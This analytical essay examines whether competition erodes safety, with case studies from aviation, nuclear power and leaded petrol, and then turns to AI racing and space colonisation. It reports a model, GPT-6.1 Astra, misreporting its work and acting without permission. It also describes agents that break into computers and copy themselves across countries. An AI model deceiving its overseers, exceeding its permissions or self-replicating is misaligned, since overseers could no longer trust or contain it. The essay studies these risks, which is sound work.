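When no team knows how capable anyone is, the level at which teams stop cutting safety rises from μ / (*e* × *n*) to

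*s* = μ / ((1 − *b*) × *e* × *n*),

where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and μ is the maximum capability. With five teams, and with *e* and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if buyers ignore safety. It falls to 60% if buyers cover half the cost of precautions, and to zero if they cover 80%. With only two teams, covering half the cost is enough.

Buyers therefore have to pay for much of an agent's safety, and for more of it as the number of rivals grows, but they don't have to make it profitable. They also have to be able to tell a safe agent from one that only looks safe. If they can't, they will reward the appearance of safety, and *b* will be close to zero for actual safety.

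### Aviation

Boudry and Friederich's best example is air travel. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's finding that deaths fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold, roughly halving every decade. The United States began letting airlines set their own fares and routes in 1978, which made competition much fiercer, and the worldwide risk kept falling.

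Boudry and Friederich explain this partly by passengers' demand for safety. Airlines advertise their safety records, and an airline that neglects safety may not survive. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, security failures came to light that led to expensive legal settlements, which contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Barnett also credits collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of American public agencies. Safety rose while airlines competed, but this does not establish that competition caused the improvement.

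Differences between airlines and between countries suggest that oversight improves safety. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a safety audit. In 2025, airlines on the audit's register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while other airlines had 2.55 (IATA, 2026). Some of that gap may be because richer, better-run airlines are more likely to join. Barnett and Reig Torra found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the countries with the weakest records as in those with the best. Even so, flying in the weakest group was about six times safer than the world average around 1970.

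Competition has also damaged aviation safety. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to match a new Airbus, and a committee of the US Congress concluded in 2020 that this pressure had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash and grounded it worldwide only after the second, less than five months later. It did not carry passengers in the United States again for about 20 months. This correction worked because someone other than Boeing had the power to ground the fleet.

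To correct a failure, people also have to find out what went wrong. IATA reports that states completed only 63% of air accident reports from 2019–2023 in line with their treaty obligations. The share was 81% in Russia and its neighbours and 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate in 2025.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power looks even safer, at least compared with the alternatives. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) estimates that if a European town of 150,000 people got all its electricity from coal, at least 25 of them would die early each year, mostly from air pollution. With nuclear power, one person would die every 33 years. The estimate assumes 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident and 2,314 from Fukushima. Some older estimates for Chernobyl run as high as 60,000, which would raise nuclear power's death rate more than twentyfold but still leave it far below coal's.

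This comparison shows that nuclear power is safe, but not that it became safer under competition. Figures from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are more useful for judging the trend. *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) puts the average number of significant reactor events per year at almost zero for more than 25 years. The NRC credits changes such as stationing at least two inspectors at every plant and requiring plants to report serious events immediately.

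The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an interest in describing its own work as a success, and the physicist Edwin Lyman is less satisfied with it. In *Aging nuclear plants, industry cost-cutting, and reduced safety oversight*, Lyman (2019) called that combination "a dangerous mix". The NRC's slides show a large fall in the estimated frequency of damage to reactor cores, but only from causes inside the plant. External hazards, such as the tsunami that wrecked the reactors at Fukushima, can add significantly to the risk.

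Nuclear power is also a weaker test of competition than aviation. State-owned companies or regulated monopolies built many of the world's reactors, and a monopoly can pass the cost of precautions on to its customers, which AI companies can't count on doing.

A few good years with AI agents would be weak evidence about the chance of a global catastrophe, because one rare disaster can cause most of the deaths from a technology. Hydropower has caused 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour since 1965, but almost all of them came from the failure of China's Banqiao dam in 1975, which killed about 171,000 people. Our World in Data calculates that without that event the rate would be 0.04, about the same as for nuclear power. Anyone who had judged dams by their record in 1974 would have missed most of the danger.

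### Leaded petrol

In the 1920s, when leaded petrol was new, workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill from tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that stops engines from knocking. Of the affected workers, 80% had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022). The accident should have served as a warning, but manufacturers resumed production after a brief pause.

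In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead, which damaged children's brains and caused heart disease and strokes in adults.

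Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson drafted the first American rule to limit lead in petrol on health grounds, which became policy in 1973. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), they recall that the oil and lead industries had blocked such limits for 50 years. The lead industry blamed poisonings on workers' careless habits. It also paid for most of the research on lead and health, and could restrict what scientists published. Before 1970, no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards.

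The industries also warned that the rule could endanger as many as 50 refineries. In the end, one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the lead limits. While Hanson was working on the rule, a lobbyist for a major manufacturer of lead additives offered him a job at a much higher salary.

Several things broke the deadlock. Congress had created the Environmental Protection Agency, and an environmental group won a court order that gave the agency 30 days to decide. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants, so carmakers needed lead-free fuel whatever they thought about lead's effect on children.

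Other countries followed slowly. New Zealand started reducing lead 14 years after the first American moves, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. The last of them, Algeria, stopped in 2021, 99 years after the additive came into use.

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) cites an estimate that the ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. If that is even roughly right, leaded petrol at its peak would have passed Bostrom and Cirkovic's marker for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, in less than nine years. An ordinary commercial product therefore probably caused a global catastrophe without any single event that people would have recognised as one. It was not existential, because people could still remove the lead.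 In the late 1970s almost 80% of young children in the United States had high levels of lead in their blood, but by the early 1990s fewer than 5% did.

Competition was only part of the reason lead stayed in petrol. A refiner that stopped adding lead on its own would have had to sell petrol that made engines knock or spend more to make better petrol, so no refiner had much reason to go first. But the makers of the additive also worked for decades to prevent regulation, and a monopoly would have had the same reason to do that.

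### What separates the good cases from the bad one

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers most | Passengers and crew | Workers and people nearby | The public, especially children |
| How soon the harm shows | Immediately | Immediately in an accident, but over decades for cancers | Over years |
| Who studies the harm | Public investigators | A regulator with inspectors at each plant | Until the 1970s, mostly scientists whom the industry paid |

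Pressure from buyers can explain only some of this pattern. Airline passengers have a reason to avoid careless airlines because they suffer in a crash. But people who buy nuclear electricity may live hundreds of kilometres from the reactor, and few choose a supplier by its safety record. Nuclear power seems to have become safer mainly because regulators could inspect plants and shut them down. Buyers did nothing to remove lead from petrol for half a century, because lead made each driver's engine run more smoothly and most of the fumes they breathed came from other people's cars.

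It therefore seems to matter most that the harm is easy to see and trace, and that someone independent of the industry has the evidence and authority to act. It also helps if a powerful business gains from the remedy, as carmakers did from unleaded petrol.

Harm from AI agents could be sudden and obvious or slow and hard to notice. If an agent deletes its owner's files, the owner will notice, complain and perhaps change supplier. If thousands of agents slowly raise rents or make laws harder to understand, the harm will be hard to notice, like lead poisoning. People could become good at preventing sudden accidents and still miss the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Buyers also wouldn't press for changes to agents that cheat strangers for their owners' benefit, because the harm would fall mostly on other people, as it did when drivers used leaded petrol.

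### How agents differ from aircraft and reactors

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems have a much wider range of uses than older technologies. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, and governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by watching the few plants that enrich uranium. AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, some of which nobody has thought of yet. Boudry and Friederich reply that this range of uses also brings many rounds of testing by people with many different requirements. They see no reason why this testing would favour selfishness.

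That is a fair reply about selfishness, but it doesn't address harm that arises from how agents interact. Testers usually examine one product at a time. In the 2010 flash crash, the selling program did what its owner had asked, and the trouble came from how other programs reacted to it. Air traffic controllers keep well-built aircraft from colliding, but rival agents have no equivalent except in a few places, such as stock exchanges.

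Engineers also understand aircraft far better than neural networks. After a crash, investigators can often trace the cause to a particular part or decision, and airlines can replace the part or change the procedure. AI developers can retrain and retest a model without knowing why it misbehaved. Boudry and Friederich say this would return engineers to an earlier stage of technology that relied more on trial and error. Trial and error can work well when each error is small, but it is a poor way to deal with irreversible mistakes.

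Military buyers further weaken the comparison with civil aviation. An airline and its passengers both want the aircraft to land safely, whereas an army may want an agent that is as dangerous as possible to everyone on the other side. Regulators may not be able to help, since the European Union's AI Act exempts systems solely for military use. Even civil aviation suffers when governments and armed groups have aims other than safety. IATA reports that GPS spoofing, in which someone sends aircraft false position signals, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and airlines can't solve that problem by competing for passengers.

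Finally, an agent, unlike an aircraft, might behave better because an inspector is watching. People would then learn less from each round of testing than they thought.

### Pauses, a withdrawn model and a weaker promise

AI companies' conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy on when to hold back a dangerous model. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model that, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

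In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) links the pause to risks the company had found in its next model, Astra. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian report, links it to the July break-in at Hugging Face and says OpenAI used the time to strengthen security, isolation and monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with limits on its hacking abilities, and said it was ready to slow down again if it couldn't ensure enough control.

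Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the model wrote better than earlier models and needed less help with long tasks, but more often misreported what it had and hadn't done. It also started tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

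A company with strong competitors gave up a more capable product because it was less trustworthy, which is good evidence that people still choose which AI systems to keep. A simple race model would not predict that decision. The tests also detected a model that deceived its users, although nobody can count the deceptions that tests miss.

But InfoCity reports that OpenAI still expects to use the model's foundation for more training and for new models in the GPT-6 series. Those models could inherit the dishonesty if it came from the foundation, but OpenAI may be able to leave it out if it came from the last stage of training. The company plans research to find the cause. Training against the lies that testers detect might also leave in place the lies they miss.

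The pauses are harder to interpret. Two weeks is about 8% of the cycle for a company that releases a major model every six months, so the delay was real but not large. By late September OpenAI had again paused the training of its most advanced models, which suggests that the August changes had not solved the problem. The makers of leaded gasoline also paused after the deaths at Bayway. A pause is a correction, rather than just an interruption, if something important has changed when work starts again and someone outside the company can check. Boeing needed outside approval before the 737 MAX could fly again, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

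### Agents that copy themselves

All of these decisions concern agents that their developers control. If agents could copy themselves onto other people's machines, developers would no longer decide which variants spread, and people would have to find the copies before they could switch them off.

The UK government's AI Security Institute separately tested the skills a model would need to replicate itself in *RepliBench* (2025). These included obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's files, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running there. The best models could rent servers and copy files past simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

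Palisade Research, a security laboratory, has since tested the steps together. An agent broke into a remote computer, installed the software it needed, copied a model onto the machine and started it. The new copy then attacked other computers. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. One agent moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a copy in each country, so the authorities in any one country could not have removed them all.

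Qwen, the model that spread this way, is open-weight, which means anyone can download its files. Once a developer has published a model's files, it can't take them back. Models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own files, so Palisade had them install Qwen instead. A company that keeps its model's files secret therefore still controls how that model spreads, but an agent based on it could release copies of another model.

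Palisade also built a simulator in which copies spread without running out of targets. One version of Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, so the number doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade describes this as an upper limit. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack. A real agent would have to find vulnerable computers with processors powerful enough to run it.

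Whether such an outbreak grows depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. In an invented example, each copy finds ten suitable computers in that time. If it succeeds on 81% of them, it makes about eight new copies, and the outbreak grows rapidly. If better security cuts the success rate to 5%, each copy makes half a copy on average, and an outbreak that starts with one copy will reach a total of about two before it dies out. At 12%, each copy makes 1.2, and the outbreak grows again. Defenders need to keep the average below one, which they can do even if some attacks succeed, by repairing software, finding copies sooner or guarding the most powerful processors.

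At the end of October, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic expects self-replicating AI soon, but considered the threat less new than it seems. Computer worms have spread across networks since the 1980s, and defenders have contained most of them. But a worm usually relies on a few fixed weaknesses and no longer spreads easily once people repair them. Palisade's agents, by contrast, had to work out how to attack each target themselves.

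A self-copying agent also doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to be hard to remove. Müller and his co-authors, quoted in Quillette, warn that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before" it reaches human-level intelligence. A less capable agent that survived on neglected servers could be more of a nuisance than a highly capable one that needed a guarded data centre. The less capable agent would probably also be less able to cause a catastrophe, unless it had time to improve.

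### Signs that control is being lost

A model that fails a test and never goes on sale is a sign that control is working, even if its behaviour is alarming. It would be more worrying if an agent failed its tests and its developer released it anyway because a rival was about to release something similar. Anthropic's new policy makes such a decision easier to imagine. It would also be more worrying if successors to GPT-6.1 Astra passed tests for honesty and then deceived their users once in use.

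The clearest sign that people were losing control of self-copying agents would be copies reappearing after removal. If security teams removed every copy they could find and found more the following month, each copy would probably be making more than one new copy on average. Control would weaken further if agents paid for their own servers, since they would no longer need to break into anything. Investigators could look for accounts that earn money, rent computing power and have no owner who can close them.

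Dependence on agents would be hard to notice because it can grow without anything going wrong. A bank or hospital may believe it can switch off its agents even though it has never tried. Regulators could require important services to run without agents for one day each year as a drill. If the drills became more difficult every year, or if operators asked to be excused because stopping the agents would be too dangerous, people would be losing the ability to stop the agents while still having the authority to do so.

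Regulators could also track investigations, as aviation authorities do. They would need to know how many serious incidents outside investigators had examined, and how much of the evidence people could check without relying on the kind of agent under investigation. The Hugging Face investigators already had to rely on one of the models involved. If companies also stopped giving outside investigators access, or resumed training after each pause without explaining what they had changed, people might not learn that the other signs had appeared.

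## Whether some actors could carry their values into space

Inspectors, regulators and security teams can correct an agent only if they can reach it. On Earth, people can search even neglected servers for a self-copying agent. An agent on its way to another star would soon be out of reach, because a pursuer that left later would have to travel faster to catch it. If agents that pursued only growth reached most of space first and kept it, the loss could be permanent, which would make the catastrophe existential. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether actors who value more than growth could still claim part of space.

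To carry their values into space, actors would first need a way to settle other stars. Nick Beckstead, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the evidence and found no book or scientific paper arguing that this is impossible in principle. The novelist Charles Stross, the only pessimist among the four people he interviewed, estimated that it would take at least 10^18 joules to bring a two-tonne craft to a tenth of light speed, and as much again to slow it down. The world took about five days to produce 10^18 joules of electricity in 2007, but the Sun gives off that much energy in about three billionths of a second. Robots would avoid many of the other difficulties, such as cosmic radiation and short human lives, and even Stross thought settlement likely if advanced AI and robotics arrived. It is less clear that anyone can build machines that work for thousands of years.

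### Why the fastest colonists would waste the most

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonisation as a race in which nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars. Colonists send out craft that he calls seeds. A seed that reaches an unoccupied star uses the material there to build an economy, which then launches more seeds. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and everyone has the same designs, but that colonists want different things and nobody controls them all.

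Suppose, as an invented example, that good stars lie ten light-years apart and that seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. One group of colonists spends everything on new seeds and launches them after 100 years. Another spends part of its output on comfortable lives and needs 110 years. The first group advances one star every 120 years and the second every 130. By the time the first group reaches its thousandth star, the second could have reached only its 923rd, and the good stars ahead of it will be taken. The frontier is then occupied by groups that spend everything on expansion, even if none of them chose that way of life for its own sake.

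Hanson's model shows how far this goes. The average number of new colonies that one colony founds is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is what the colony can spend on seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the very front, *G* has to equal 1. If it were 2, colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, lose more seeds, and still keep up their numbers while pulling ahead. Some of them would do so, and their descendants would form the new front. Colonists therefore turn every surplus into speed. If each colony launches a million seeds, 999,999 of them fail on average.

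They would also devote far more resources to making seeds tougher. Suppose that a plain seed has a one in a trillion chance of surviving the journey. A seed that can penetrate twice as far faces only as much danger over the whole journey as a plain seed faces over half of it, so its chance is one in a million. Doubling its toughness again raises the chance to one in a thousand. The first doubling would justify using up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

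*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a chapter Hanson published ten years later, describes life at the front. Colonists would have few luxuries, use up a star's resources as fast as they could, and ignore what happened there after their seeds had left. Those who fell behind through bad luck would take almost any gamble to catch up. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

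One of those assumptions is that nobody stops the race early. Hanson says a strong and stable central government could, in principle, hold all colonists to a slower pace. It would have to act while the economy around the Sun was still growing quickly and technology was improving fast, because richer and more advanced expeditions could then overtake anyone who broke the rules. Once growth slowed, the fastest colonists could no longer be caught, and each year would take them farther from any threat or reward the government could offer.

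### What colonists behind the frontier could do

The front of the wave is thin, and most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind it. In 1998 Hanson expected very few colonists there, all of them hurrying to catch up. His later chapter allows that a few colonists might give up the race and stay after their colony has launched its seeds. Selection works only weakly against this, because it hinders the race so little. Even a few such settlements could later send out seeds to fill the empty stars around them.

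Settlers who left the race could want almost anything, because the race would not have selected them for what they did afterward. Hanson also assumes that even a moderately developed settlement can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, so the first to settle a place can keep it for a very long time. The race would then determine who reached each star, but only partly how they used it.

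This helps only actors who were near the front to begin with, since only they can leave settlers behind. If nobody stayed, Hanson expects the colonists to leave something like a forest after a wildfire, with the easily used resources consumed and the slower ones largely untouched. Latecomers might therefore find something to live on, although the best resources would be gone.

### Shulman's reply

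In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that colonists with better aims could keep up with their fastest rivals for almost the whole expansion. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits him with the first argument of this kind. Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people living happy and interesting lives, while the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. The first can also expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start creating good lives. Until then, the two civilisations' probes differ mainly in their instructions.

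Those instructions would weigh very little. A probe already needs an AI system, star charts and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create good lives later might add a billionth to that. The stored data is in turn a small part of the probe's mass, most of which is fuel, engines, shielding and machinery. Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by

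10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light-years.

Light covers that distance in less than four days. An uneven gap between stars or a collision with a meteorite would make far more difference. The trillionth is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. If the penalty were a million times larger, the probe would fall 10,000 light-years behind, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

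Because the universe is expanding, the race between probes has an end, and a tiny advantage has no time to build up. More distant galaxies recede faster, and Shulman says no probe could ever reach those beyond a few billion light-years. In an endless race, any handicap would eventually make a probe lose. Probes slower by one part in a trillion would fall a trillion light-years behind over a trillion trillion light-years, and the faster ones would surround them. In the earlier example, a selfish variant with a 5% advantage needed 94 cycles to grow from 1% of the population to half. With an advantage of a trillionth, it would need about 4.6 trillion cycles, but a journey of 10 billion light-years in ten-light-year steps has only a billion.

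The race for unclaimed galaxies would eventually end, which also limits how many resources anyone would burn. Colonists far behind the front could dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice forward, speeding up the leaders by a trillionth for a while. Shulman accepts that colonists with better aims would do some of this early on, because the extra territory would be worth more than the resources they burned. They would stop once few unclaimed galaxies remained, and they would have no reason to burn the last ones.

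### Whether values would last the journey

Selection requires variation, and Shulman expects probes to vary very little. Animals mutate in every generation, but a computer can compare several copies of a file and correct the odd one out. Suppose each digit has a one in a million chance of being wrong in any given copy. If the computer uses the majority value from three copies, a digit will be wrong only when at least two copies have an error there, a chance of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred quadrillion.

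A probe's instructions can be copied exactly, but the probe also has to learn, repair itself and design successors for places that nobody has seen. Two probes with identical instructions might come to interpret them differently. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that an AI system and a probe billions of light-years away could exchange only a few thoughts over billions of years. If the system expected the probe's values to diverge, it might see no benefit in sending one, but an actor that didn't mind the divergence would send its probe anyway.

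Hanson agreed in a comment replying to Shulman that actors who controlled a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of whatever remained unburned. But he said they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use a star for their own purposes only after it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He wrote that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

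Making a probe keep its makers' purpose for billions of years is a different problem, but nobody has solved it either. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported what it had done on tasks its users could check, and a probe would have no supervision at all. Shulman's argument is strong if engineers learn to build such a system. Otherwise, the instructions might add almost no weight to the probe but also have almost no effect on what it does.

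### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's reply is a special case of what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019, the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy, so they have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it with an extra move already on the board.

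Suppose that agents who care about people control 60% of the world's resources, and agents who care only about making paper clips control the rest. The first group can use any strategy for growth that the second can, such as building factories, making alliances or launching probes. The first group should therefore still have about 60% of the resources at the end, when it can use them to create good lives while the second group makes paper clips with the rest.

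People themselves could not keep up with either side. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed these questions in a July 2025 talk, expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive eventually, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to watch their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. Similarly, AI agents could do the competing in service of people's values.

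If the assumption holds, actors can keep a share they already have. This does not help people who lose control of their agents before the first probe leaves, as the owners do in Critch's story of the production web. The assumption also does not account for how much the two sides waste while they copy each other.

### Where copying fails

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is a power-maximiser, an agent that values growth and resource use for their own sake. He first called such agents "locusts", as Shulman had, but later regretted the word because it implies they are pests.

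Suppose that burning a galaxy would bring a probe to the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something, even for paper clips, would hesitate. A power-maximiser would burn it, because it has no other use for the galaxy. If burning one galaxy would gain three others, all the competitors would burn it, as Shulman expects. The power-maximiser therefore has an advantage only where burning destroys more than it gains, for example where burning three galaxies gains only one. Nobody knows how often such trades arise or whether they bring much speed, so its overall advantage is uncertain.

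An agent with good values may also be at a disadvantage if it refuses to lie, steal or break its promises and its rival does not. The most effective strategy might even involve tyranny or great suffering, and an agent that copied it would destroy part of what it was competing for. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith warns that this is a small sample of the strategies that might be possible. Moral limits can help an agent, since others will make deals with an agent they trust, but this matters less when rivals meet only once or when one is strong enough to take what it wants.

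People are also fragile. An agent that cares about them has to protect their air, water and food, while a rival made only of machines does not. This might add little to what a space probe has to carry, since the probe could bring instructions for creating people after it arrived. The greater weakness would be on Earth, where a rival that could threaten billions of people might force concessions from the agents that care about them, including agents elsewhere in space.

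Some rivals might care less whether their values drift. A careful agent tests each new design before trusting it with a colony, while a careless one launches the design as soon as it works. If testing slowed the careful agent by 1%, it would fall 100 million light-years behind over a distance of 10 billion light-years. Shulman's extra instructions would put it a hundredth of a light-year behind. The careful agent could avoid most of the delay from testing by testing one design thoroughly at the start and then copying it exactly, but it would be at a disadvantage if conditions along the way kept requiring new designs. This seems a more serious threat to Shulman's argument than the weight of the instructions.

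Carlsmith concedes that his method is a little unfair, because he can choose the most awkward rival from all possible value systems. Real rivals might have moral limits or fragile creatures of their own to protect. Somebody would also have to build the power-maximisers, and Shulman doubts that many people would support an expensive mission whose only purpose was to expand. Carlsmith answers that nobody has to build one deliberately. Agents that come to value power a little more for its own sake may do slightly better than others, so competition could gradually produce power-maximisers.

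### What agreements can and cannot do

Agreement is the usual remedy for a wasteful race. Suppose that two civilisations compete for 100 star systems. If they race, they burn 60 systems as fuel and keep 20 each. If they agree on a border and travel slowly, they burn 10 and keep 45 each. Competition is negative-sum here, as in the Tullock contest. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems of this kind because none of the competitors wants the waste.

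A power-maximiser does want it. Burning the 60 systems is part of what it values, so an offer to save them is no inducement. In the earlier bargaining example, each agent expected 50 units of electricity from a fight, less losses of 10, so both preferred any division that gave each of them at least 40. Now suppose that the first agent loses nothing by fighting and values the fight itself, and the weapons it would build, as much as 15 units. It expects

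50 + 15 = 65

from fighting and will accept nothing less. The second agent still expects 40, so it will give up at most 60. No division satisfies them both.

If the first agent valued the fight at only 5 units, it would accept 55, and peace would still be possible. The less an agent cares about anything except growth, the more it would have to be given to keep the peace. Giving resources to a power-maximiser is also dangerous, because it would use them to become stronger and then demand more. Carlsmith concludes that restraint can be a virtue between rivals who would both rather stop, but is pointless towards an opponent that will never return it. Others would have to prevent a power-maximiser from arising, keep it weak or be able to hold it off.

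### Whether defence would be cheap in space

A settlement could easily hold off attackers under defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. If one unit of defence could defeat 100 units of attack, a settlement could devote 1% of its resources to defence and be safe from an equal rival that devoted everything to attack. If ten such rivals joined forces, it would need only 10%. If one unit of defence could defeat only one unit of attack, the settlement would need all its resources to hold off a single such rival and would have nothing left for good lives.

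Distance is the main reason to expect cheap defence. An attacker has to bring its weapons across light-years of space, while the defender has a whole star's energy at hand. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk made this argument and put the chance of defence dominance, in most respects, at perhaps 80%. Leaving power-maximisers entirely unchecked would then lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation:

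0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 100% = 20%.

That calculation assumes that power-maximisers cost nothing if defence is cheap. But cheap defence also protects whatever they reach first. If they took 30% of the available resources before anyone else arrived, the expected loss would be

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100% = 44%.

The 80% is one person's judgement, and the same commenter gave reasons to doubt it. The most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge attacks, so they would take a lot of resources to defend. An attacker might also be able to set off chain reactions, such as making stars explode. The worst would be vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread outward and destroy everything it reached. The commenter put the chance that agents could cause it at around 40%, based on reports from the best-informed people they had heard from.

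Vacuum decay would gain nobody any territory, so the commenter excluded it from the definition of defence dominance. Hanson similarly says that long-range weapons might destroy a settlement with little effort but not capture it. Such weapons would be of little use to an invader that wanted the settlement's resources, but they would still be useful for extortion, or to an agent that valued destruction. If any small group could cause vacuum decay, everyone would need some way to police everyone else, even if they could guard their own borders well.

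Assadi gives a precedent for safety through distance. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Their protection ended when ships improved. The expansion of the universe could provide a more lasting barrier, since in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from each other. Settlers would have to survive until then. The same barrier would also protect a cruel regime, because no outsider could rescue its victims.

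### Three ways out of competition

Defence that takes few resources is one of three conditions that Assadi thinks could prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer without anyone deciding that humanity should.

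A world government could prevent such an outcome by banning practices that give an advantage but that few people want. Countries might form such a government voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest after a sudden burst of growth. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. The government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a small part of the time left before the Earth stops supporting life.

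Strong coordination among independent powers could achieve the same result without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along by one spot each day and enforced the system themselves. AI agents might do the same on a far larger scale with the jointly built enforcers described earlier, if neither side could tamper with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it can be to prevent tampering. Contestants had to write innocent-looking software for checking that a country was dismantling nuclear warheads. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material.

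If none of the three conditions held, Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future. On that view, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where the second probability supposes that there is no world government, and the third that there is neither a world government nor strong coordination. He doesn't fill in the numbers. If someone put the first two at 70% each and took the commenter's 20% for the third, the result would be about 10%. To bring it below 1% without changing the first two, they would have to be 98% sure that defence would be cheap. The calculation applies only if people survive and keep control of AI until then, so the chance of an earlier catastrophe reduces it.

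### The price of control

The first two conditions could require a frightening amount of control. Carlsmith says that to keep power-maximisers from winning, authorities might have to ban anyone from creating them, and perhaps limit space travel, reproduction, military power and technical progress. They would have to look for unwanted values inside their own institutions as well as among their rivals. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

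Such a government might be worse than the competition it prevented. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its leaders would see no evidence that a better way of life was possible. This is Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton. People who campaign for a world government also can't be sure of getting the version they want.

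Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested a narrower rule that would allow every set of values except pure growth. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if power-maximisers were the only serious problem, but authorities would still have to decide where to draw the line. A company that values expansion somewhat more than its customers do is not a power-maximiser, though competition might turn it into one over many generations. The rule would also have to be in force before anyone launched a probe that nobody could catch. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on power-maximisers, despite the risks.

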